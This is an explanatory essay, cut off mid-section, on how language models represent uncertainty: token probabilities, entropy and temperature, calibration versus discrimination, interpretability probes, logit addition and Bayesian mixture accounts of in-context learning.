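# Do language models register uncertainty as they write? Competing continuations, calibration and the recognition of unfamiliar ground

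## What does a language model compute before each word, and what could uncertainty mean for it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They write by computing the probabilities, picking a piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Because each piece is picked from weighted alternatives, something that looks like uncertainty is present at each word. It is less clear whether it should be called uncertainty, since a model can spread probability across many continuations when a prompt has no wrong answer, and can assign nearly all of it to a false statement.

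Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of the practical problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The disagreement was a good sign that the model didn't know the date, but a user who asked only once would have seen one date and no warning.

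### From text to a probability for every token

Before the network runs, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which are usually words or parts of words. A common word is one token, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may take several.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in these terms, and much of the later research on the insides of models uses them too.

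Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and seems to do much of the recall of stored facts. Both read the stream and add something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update for layer $\ell$ in essentially this form:

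$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. GPT-3 has 96 layers and makes 192 such additions at every position, two in each layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it. The vector can thus carry information that no later layer uses.

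Take the prompt "My favourite colour is". Attention can carry information about "favourite" and "colour" forward to the position of "is", and the final vector at that position determines what comes next. One last matrix converts the vector into a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this last step as a normalisation of the vector, a multiplication by the matrix, and then the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities:

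$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The operator chooses the temperature $T$, which has no effect at $T = 1$. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so every token gets a positive share and the shares add up to one.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, "blue", "green", "red" and "purple", with logits of 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.69. (A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more, and all of them get some probability.) The exponentials of these logits are about 8, 4, 2 and 2, which sum to 16. Dividing each by the sum gives next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

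Entropy puts a number on how spread out this is. It weights the surprise of each outcome, $\log_2(1/p)$, by the outcome's probability:

$$H = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy would be zero if "blue" had all the probability, and 2 bits, the maximum for four options, if all four colours were equally likely.

Only now does chance come in. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to the probabilities, "blue" half the time, and the whole computation starts again with the longer text. Some routines first discard the unlikely tokens. Temperature acts just before the draw, and it changes the spread considerably:

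| Temperature | blue | green | red | purple | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.261 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 1.94 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the colours or anything inside the network. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) nevertheless treats a change of temperature as, in effect, a change of language model. Entropy depends on temperature, so an entropy figure means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

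Each token opens a new set of branches, so the possible answers form a tree, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, and fifty give about 0.005. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, warn against using this product as a measure of confidence, because it shrinks with length whether or not the answer is right. The product also doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in substance. In an example borrowed from Herbold and Lemmerich, a model asked for the capital of Scotland might produce "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh" or "Glasgow". These are three paths through the tree, but the first two give the same answer.

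### A flat distribution has more than one cause

If the prompt were instead "The month in which Adam Kalai was born is", a model might assign 0.5 to July, 0.25 to June and 0.125 each to January and May. The entropy would again be 1.75 bits, as it was for the colours, but the spread would have a different source. Spreading probability over several answers is correct for the colours because people have different favourites. Kalai has only one birth month, so here the spread comes from a gap in what the model has learned, and in this invented case all four candidates are wrong.

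Statisticians have names for the two cases, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the standard introduction in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty lies in the question itself, which may be ambiguous or have many good answers. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the usual practical test: better training data or a better model can reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

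A single entropy figure mixes uncertainty from missing knowledge with uncertainty from having several valid answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that a language model's output probabilities tend to flatten when the model lacks the answer, which makes entropy attractive as a warning sign, but that a model that has the answer may also produce several valid replies. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when questions had several correct answers, uncertainty scores rose under every method it tested, because each correct answer took probability from the others. The scores of right answers then moved closer to those of wrong ones. The opposite error occurred on ambiguous questions, which nobody could answer as written. The models settled on one reading, apparently at random, and their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they simply got wrong.

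One way to distinguish the causes of uncertainty is to clarify the question and measure how much the uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) did this with AmbigQA, a collection of questions, many of which have more than one reading. The experimenters drew ten answers to each question, scored how much they varied, and compared the scores before and after a clarification. Uncertainty fell most where the question's ambiguity had caused it and least where the model lacked knowledge. It still fell a little when knowledge was lacking, because a clearer question also helps a model retrieve what it has learned, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide to the cause.

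A stronger worry about the output distribution is that the entropy of a softmax output reliably captures only data uncertainty, an earlier view that *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes. A flat distribution doesn't show why it is flat, and nothing in the softmax formula forces the distribution to be flat on an unfamiliar input. Language models often do produce flatter distributions when they lack an answer, but this is a result of training that experiments have to establish case by case.

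The distinction is also less clear than the colour and birthday examples suggest. Suppose the evidence has ruled out all but two possible models of the world, and each predicts a different answer with certainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) uses a case like this to show that researchers mean incompatible things by model uncertainty. That uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many remain. Other researchers define it by how well the training data supports a prediction.

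*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither of the usual categories. It does not come from randomness in the world, and no amount of further data of the usual kind would remove it, but one observation from a different source would. For example, if a person's birthday appears nowhere on the web, another trillion tokens of web text would not help, but their birth certificate would. Herbold and Lemmerich find the border between the two categories so unclear in practice that they measure total uncertainty instead. That is reasonable for their purpose, but anyone who wants to know whether a model registers its own ignorance has to rule out data uncertainty, and the rough contrast between the colour and the birthday is clear enough for most experiments.

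### When is a confidence score any good?

Researchers also need a way to check confidence scores against the truth, and the result depends partly on the kind of model they test. A base model has learned only to predict text, and the scoring rule used in its training rewards probabilities that match how often things occur in that text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using examples, human preferences or rewards, and it isn't guaranteed to preserve that match.

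The usual standard for a confidence score is calibration, which means agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this they sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

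$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A forecaster can achieve a perfect ECE of zero without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Ann answers ten questions, gets six right, and gives each answer a confidence of 60%. All ten answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero even though her confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong.

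Ann's confidence scores lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Ann's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, all of them ties, so her AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random confidence scores.

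Ben gets the same six right. He gives 99% confidence to those and 90% to the four he gets wrong. All 24 pairs are in the correct order, so his AUROC is a perfect 1. But his calibration is poor. With ten equal-width bins, his ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.90|, or about 0.37.

Ben's fault is much easier to repair than Ann's. Anyone who has seen his record can learn to read "99%" as right and "90%" as wrong, but Ann always says 60%, so her confidence can't show which of her answers are right. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, states the general rule that remapping confidence scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. Miscalibration often has a very simple fix. Guo and colleagues found that dividing all the logits by one fitted number, the temperature in the softmax formula, worked surprisingly well for most of the image and text classifiers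 they tested.

The difference matters in practice. Grimbly tested seven models on AfriMMLU, which puts school and university exam questions into African languages, and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. A model that declined the questions it was least confident about until its error rate fell to the English level could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration lowered the ECE but did not raise that percentage. Part of the gap may reflect harder questions, since confidence also ranks answers poorly on the hardest English items, and Grimbly does not claim to have separated the effect of difficulty from that of language.

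Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Good calibration therefore does not show that a model's confidence can reliably identify which answers to distrust.

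Both measures apply to any number offered as confidence. Mao and colleagues sort confidence estimates into four types: token probabilities, the confidence a model states in words, the agreement between repeated answers, and signals from the network's internal states. Obtaining the internal signals requires some extra tools.

### Instruments for looking inside the network

A language model computes its output distribution through a long series of intermediate vectors, called activations, which may contain information about uncertainty that the distribution does not show. Research on uncertainty often uses four tools to study activations, and some support much stronger claims than others.

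A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether the coming answer will be right. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. If behaviour changes in the expected way, that is evidence that what the vector encodes affects behaviour. Activation patching replaces some activations with ones from a run on a different input and measures how much the output changes, which shows where in the network the difference between the inputs has its effect. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, are directions in activation space that researchers can often match to a recognisable concept, and they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for.

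Probes are popular and take little compute, but it is very easy to read too much into their results. A probe can decode information that the network does not use, such as information left in the residual stream from earlier computation. It may also detect something that only correlates with its target. For example, a probe for uncertainty could respond to rare names, which tend to appear in questions that models get wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes, which other methods must then test.

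Experiments support this warning. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into sparse autoencoder features and compared the features a probe relied on with those that drove the model's output. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Many of the probe's features carried information but had little effect on the output.

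Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the object positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count very accurately from the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer. The exact pattern may not carry over to text, because these were image models with a narrow task, but the study does show that a probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

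Interventions also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector may disturb several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. If removing a piece of information changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. The label on a sparse autoencoder feature, such as "uncertainty", is a researcher's guess until an intervention supports it. The most convincing studies use a probe or an autoencoder to find a candidate signal, then use steering or patching to check that it affects the model's behaviour.

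### Five questions to keep apart

The claim that a model "knows when it is unsure" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. Is the output spread out? Token probabilities or repeated sampling can settle this. For Kalai's birthday the answer was plainly yes, since three attempts gave three dates. Spread alone does not reveal whether the question or the model is the cause.

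2. Does an internal signal exist? Here the issue is whether the activations contain information about uncertainty, ideally beyond what the output probabilities already give away. A probe can answer this one, provided that it is reading uncertainty and not some companion of it.

3. Does the model use the signal? This needs an intervention. If researchers push the signal up and the model declines to answer more often, or push it down and the model starts guessing, the signal plays a part in behaviour.

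4. Does the model report it? A report may be a percentage, a hedge or an "I don't know". Yona and colleagues propose a useful standard for an honest one: "I am uncertain" should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if someone asked again. By that standard DeepSeek-V3 failed on the birthday, where its replies varied and none of them said so.

5. Does the signal track the model's ignorance? A model may give the same wrong answer every time, with a low entropy, a quiet internal signal and a confident report that all agree with one another. Only a comparison with the truth exposes this case, and discrimination is the measure that matters for it. Even a signal that passed this test would leave open the philosophical dispute over whether the model is uncertain in the sense that a person is.

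## How do competing expectations combine into one prediction?

Many things influence a next-token distribution, including the kind of document. Grammar rules out most words, a remembered fact favours one name, and an earlier sentence may favour another. A model has to combine all of this into one set of probabilities, and how it does so affects how certain the result looks.

Suppose two sources assign probabilities to the same two options, the first (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.2, 0.8). Averaging them gives (0.55, 0.45). Multiplying them option by option gives 0.18 and 0.08, which become about (0.69, 0.31) when rescaled to sum to one.

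Averaging makes sense when one source is right and nobody knows which, while multiplying makes sense when the sources bring separate evidence that all applies. The two methods differ more when one source is nearly certain. If one source gives (0.999, 0.001) and the other gives (0.2, 0.8), the average leaves 0.40 on the second option, but the normalized product leaves only 0.004, so a single source can nearly rule out an option under multiplication. Multiplication also raises confidence when sources agree. Two sources that both give (0.8, 0.2) average to (0.8, 0.2) but multiply to (0.94, 0.06), which is too confident if the second source merely repeats the first.

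Language models multiply expectations together in the arithmetic at the network's last step. There is also a theory that the model as a whole behaves as though it were averaging them.

### Adding logits multiplies preferences

Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are sums too. If $z_i^{(c)}$ is the amount that component $c$ adds to the logit of token $i$, then at a temperature of 1 the softmax formula gives

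$$p_i \propto e^{z_i^{(1)} + z_i^{(2)} + \dots} = e^{z_i^{(1)}} \times e^{z_i^{(2)}} \times \dots$$

Adding logits therefore multiplies odds. In the example above, the first source gives the first option odds of 9 to 1, and the second source gives it odds of 1 to 4. Adding their logits gives the first option odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of 0.69.

The components are the original token vector, the MLPs and the attention heads, which work side by side within each attention layer. Just before the last matrix, a normalisation step rescales the whole sum by a factor that depends on all of its parts, so the split into contributions is exact only once that factor is fixed. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, advises on a course page that one can "lightly ignore" this step when building intuition.

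Elhage and colleagues worked out what the parts of the sum do in very small models. A model with no layers can predict only from the current token, so the best it can learn is a table of which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with one layer of attention and no MLPs combines this table with several others that also take account of one earlier token. For example, if "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", an attention head can raise the logit of "mind".

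These small models also make errors that show how the combination works. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head computes which earlier words to attend to separately from how those words affect the prediction, so it cannot represent every three-way combination separately. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. In larger models, later layers read what earlier ones have added, so the terms in the final sum are not independent.

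The same method can trace a conflict between memory and context. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The study used 10,000 prompts for which the model completed the sentence correctly when the false statement was absent. It then converted each component's output into logits for the true answer ("Apple") and the answer in the context ("Google"). GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, gave the context's answer the higher probability in 96% of cases. Most of that answer's advantage came from attention in the later layers.

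Two attention heads accounted for about 70% of the push toward the true answer, "Apple". Unexpectedly, they attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, and did little to raise that of "Apple". When the experimenters multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the true answer came out ahead in about 50% of cases, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, changing three attention values raised the figure from 30% to 50%.

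A small change to the right terms changed the answer, which is good evidence that the additive description captures something causal, but weaker evidence that a few heads always decide conflicts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on both models but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model from Meta.

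Adding contributions together can also hide opposition between them. If one component adds 5 to a token's logit and another subtracts 5, the logit is the same as if neither had contributed. The output distribution therefore can't show whether the components opposed each other, but the residual stream might, because contributions that lie in different directions can both remain there.

### Averaging over guesses about the text

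The second sense of combination starts from the fact that text comes from many kinds of source. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigned "Polish" the highest probability, though no one had trained it on lists of this form. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to infer what kind of document the text came from, such as a short biography, and that the examples pointed to a kind in which a nationality follows a name.

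They call each kind of document a concept. An ideal predictor weights the concepts by how well they fit the prompt and averages their predictions:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{next} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

The paper's integral allows for a continuous range of concepts. The weights $p(c \mid \text{prompt})$ come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of a concept by the probability of the text so far given that concept.

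A case with two coins shows the whole calculation. The first coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. Someone picks one at random, keeps the choice hidden and flips it twice, getting two heads. The first coin had a 0.64 chance of producing two heads and the second a 0.09 chance. The probability that it is the first coin is now 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09), or 0.88. The prediction for the next flip averages over the two coins:

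$$0.88 \times 0.8 + 0.12 \times 0.3 \approx 0.74$$

Before any flips, the prediction was 0.55. If the third flip is a tail, the probability of the first coin falls to 0.67 and the prediction falls to 0.64.

In this example, each flip multiplies the odds between the coins, by about 2.7 for a head and 0.29 for a tail, and the prediction then averages over the remaining uncertainty. A network whose last step only adds logits can produce such an average, but not by adding the logits that each hypothesis would give. For the two sources at the start, adding log-odds gives 0.81, but the average requires 0.20. Nonlinear steps in earlier layers would have to correct for the difference. The additive account describes only the final arithmetic, so it is compatible with the mixture account of what the whole network might compute.

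Xie and colleagues also proved that a predictor of this kind can learn from prompts that look unlike its training data. Lists of examples contain odd jumps, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that rarely occur in ordinary text. The proof shows that the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially as examples are added, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the odd jumps obscure. It makes the large assumptions that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the right concept is among those it has learned. Small networks trained on artificial text with this structure did learn from examples in the prompt, and they lost much of this ability when the hidden concepts were removed from the training data.

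The average also loses information. Someone who knows that a coin has a bias of 0.74 and someone who is 88% sure that they have the first coin make the same prediction for the next flip, but only the second person would change it after a tail. They also assign different chances to two more heads, 0.55 for the known coin and 0.57 for the hidden one. A single next-token distribution does not distinguish these states of knowledge, which is the same difficulty as telling data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

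### Does model behaviour look like a mixture?

The beginning of a garden-path sentence suggests one reading, but the ending requires another. "The employees understood the contract" might continue with "very well", which makes the contract the object of "understood", or with "would be changed", which makes it the subject of a new clause. A model that gives weight to both readings should sometimes produce each kind of continuation.

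Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, drew 100 completions for each of many such prompts and used a parser to sort them by reading. They tested GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The shares below are averages over about 20 prompts of each type:

| Example prompt | Reading counted | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
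| The employees understood the contract … | "contract" starts a new clause | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Even though the band left the party … | "party" starts the main clause | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Mary thinks that the pants suit … | "suit" is a verb | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

The models' completions usually included both readings, but in widely varying proportions. Adding a cue shifted these proportions as expected from a mixture. With "that" before "the contract", nearly all completions took the second reading. The sampling settings mattered less. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced GPT-2's share for the first type of prompt from 0.27 to 0.23.

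Some completions don't fit a clean mixture. After "As the couple danced the tango began", only one reading is possible, and a Bayesian reader would drop the other. GPT-2 produced "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned", which appears to treat the tango both as what the couple danced and as what began. Aina and Linzen estimate that such blends made up 25% of GPT-2's completions when the only cue came after the ambiguous word. They resemble the "keep … in bay" errors of very small models. The same additive arithmetic may be the cause, but the study did not look inside the networks.

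Sequences of coin flips allow a more exact comparison because the competing hypotheses are simple. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a repeating pattern of heads and tails and asked whether the process behind it was random. With few flips, the model put high probability on "random". Past a certain length, which varied with the pattern, it quickly switched to favouring a non-random process with high probability. When asked to continue the sequence, one version of the model made a similar switch from random-looking flips to exact repetition, while another changed more smoothly. One open model with 70 billion parameters made similar judgements about randomness.

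Averaging over several hypotheses can make a model's predictions switch suddenly, so a sudden switch is weaker evidence than it looks for the inference that the model selects one hypothesis at a time. Suppose a model is predicting a series of coin flips, and the odds against a particular pattern start at 1,024 to 1. Each flip that fits the pattern is certain under the pattern and has a probability of one half under a fair coin, so it doubles the odds in the pattern's favour. The pattern has a probability of 6% after six matching flips, 50% after ten and 94% after fourteen. The evidence grows steadily, but most of the change in probability happens between the sixth and fourteenth flips.

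Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) later used this S-shaped curve as their model in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from a character whose views it would not normally express, then measured the probability that it would answer the next yes-or-no question in character. Their formula adds the log of the prior odds to the log of the evidence from the examples and converts the total into a probability. The formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

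The fit required one departure from the simplest Bayesian account, in which independent examples count equally on average. Each further example had to count for less than the one before. Adding a steering vector to the activations moved the curve much as changing the prior odds would, so addition inside the network acted like multiplying the odds between hypotheses.

### Traces of the weights inside the network

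If a model averages over hypotheses, its activations might contain the weight it gives each one. This is hard to test on natural text because nobody knows the correct weights, so researchers have trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources whose hidden workings they control.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), by Adam Shai and colleagues, used a source that moves between three hidden states and emits symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after every symbol. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) gives the rule for optimal prediction with the same kind of source, which is to average the states' next-symbol predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points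 an ideal observer can reach form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the final activations of a network trained on the symbols that closely reproduced this fractal.

A reader of text has to infer both which source is active and what state that source is in. Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on a mixture of two such sources, with one source chosen for each sequence. A linear map recovered the ideal observer's probabilities from the activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The same procedure reached about 0.45 on an untrained network, so linear maps can find a fair amount even in activations that training has not shaped.

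The activations also held more information than the next prediction required. Describing the ideal observer's state of knowledge takes five numbers here, while a probability distribution over three possible symbols takes only two. Contexts with the same next-symbol distribution could therefore occupy different points in the activations, because they had different implications for later symbols. The prediction of 0.74 in the coin example loses this information. Larger models also have room for such information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the conversion to logits uses only a small part of the residual stream, with fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands on tightly constrained prompts.

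In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used data closer to English than artificial symbols, hiding a known variable in text written by a model. While Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote, Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight feature directions arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the resulting 400,000 documents, without giving it any information about the steering.

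The new model's activations tracked the hidden variable imperfectly. A linear map from the activations to an ideal observer's probabilities had an $R^2$ of 0.49. The most likely state according to this map was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which had the steered model's exact probabilities, and 12.5% for guessing. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. It matched the new model before the first change in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help. This suggests that the new model had learned how the variable moves as well as how to recognise it.

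These are all probe results, so they don't show whether the networks use the information. They do make it plausible that training on next-token prediction alone leads a network to track competing hypotheses. It is much less certain whether large models do this for the hypotheses that matter in ordinary questions.

### The martingale objection

A Bayesian reasoner has to meet strict conditions, and language models often fail them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a condition that applies when the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. Given $n$ observations, the prediction for the next one should equal the prediction for any later one:

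$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

Imagining future data should not change a reasoner's average prediction. After two heads, the two-coin observer predicts another head with probability 0.738. If the observer imagines a third flip, a head would raise the prediction to 0.775, and a tail, which has probability 0.262, would lower it to 0.635. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, is 0.738. Mathematicians call a sequence like this, with no average drift, a martingale.

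Falck and colleagues gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families a set of observations, let them generate more, and checked for drift. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100 more. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a written version about patients with symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

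Repeated long runs of generated flips can separate a model's uncertainty about which coin is in play from the randomness of the flips, which a single prediction can't do. If the runs settle at different rates of heads, the spread between them measures the model's uncertainty about the coin. This method depends on the martingale condition. If predictions drift as the model reads its own output, part of the spread comes from the drift, and the two sources of uncertainty are no longer clearly separated.

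The failures on short runs are stronger evidence against the mixture account than those on long runs, because small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step would go astray in 63% of runs of 100 steps. Falck and colleagues allow for this, which is why they rely mainly on short runs.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) treats how closely models approximate Bayesian reasoning as a matter of degree. Models change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order, which an ideal observer of such data would never do. The effect can be measured as a loss in predictive accuracy, and a small loss means a close approximation. The paper also compares models with a cruder rule that takes the observed frequency as the true probability. After two coin tosses that both land heads, this rule gives heads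 a probability of 1, whereas a Bayesian who starts with every bias equally likely gives 0.75. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there was little data.

Another reply is that order usually matters in text. Ray and colleagues illustrate this with "I not you kid". It is reasonable for a model trained on documents in which topics and speakers change to give position some weight, and a Bayesian who thought the coin might be swapped halfway through would fail the same test. But almost any pattern of predictions is Bayesian under some set of hypotheses, so the mixture account has content only if researchers name the hypotheses in advance and predict behaviour from them. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues did this for one narrow task, but no one has done it for open-ended text.

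Newer tests of larger models have had mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) examined base models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) states its favourable conclusion in its title. *BayesBench* (2026) tracked models' predictions over 100 flips of coins with three different biases. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of small models often stayed too close to the middle. Larger models frequently became overconfident, moving towards 0 or 1 when the correct answer was far from either.

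Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context without reasoning. Models that reason step by step did far better. They computed posteriors exactly when the problem gave them the necessary probabilities, stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and could use code to approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. But the mixture account describes how the network forms the distribution behind each token, and a model's success at working through Bayes' rule in its text is only weak evidence of how it does that.

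### What combination can't reveal

Treating a prediction as a combination of expectations explains much about how probability is spread across possible continuations. It also explains how a new cue can abruptly change the prediction, and how components with conflicting predictions can produce a confident output. But even a perfect mixture can only divide probability among the hypotheses it contains.

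The two coins show how serious this limit is. Suppose the hidden coin is actually fair, a possibility the observer has never considered, and 40 flips give 20 heads. After applying Bayes' rule correctly to every flip, the observer is 99.6% sure that the hidden coin is the second one, since a bias of 0.3 fits the flips better than 0.8 does. The observer therefore predicts heads with a probability of 0.30, when the true probability is 0.50.

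The second coin would produce 20 or more heads in 40 flips less than 1% of the time, so an observer who also checked how well the favoured hypothesis fits the data would have good reason to doubt both hypotheses. The weights alone don't show this, because they only compare the hypotheses with each other.

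## Why does learning to predict text produce calibrated answers?

The observer in the coin example kept predicting heads with a probability of 0.30 although half the flips came up heads, and nothing in Bayes' rule penalised the mismatch. Training a base model penalises such mismatches through a scoring rule called log loss, or cross-entropy, which compares the model's next-token distribution with the actual next token at every position in the training text. Training then adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

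### Log loss and honest probabilities

The log loss for one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

Suppose that in a certain kind of context one particular continuation appears 70% of the time. A model that gives it probability $p$ pays $-\ln p$ in those cases and $-\ln(1-p)$ in the others, so its average loss and the slope of that loss are

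$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-0.7}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the loss has its only minimum at 0.7. The table compares log loss with a linear rule that charges $1-p$ in place of $-\ln p$:

| Prediction | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it doesn't | Average log loss | Average linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
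| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

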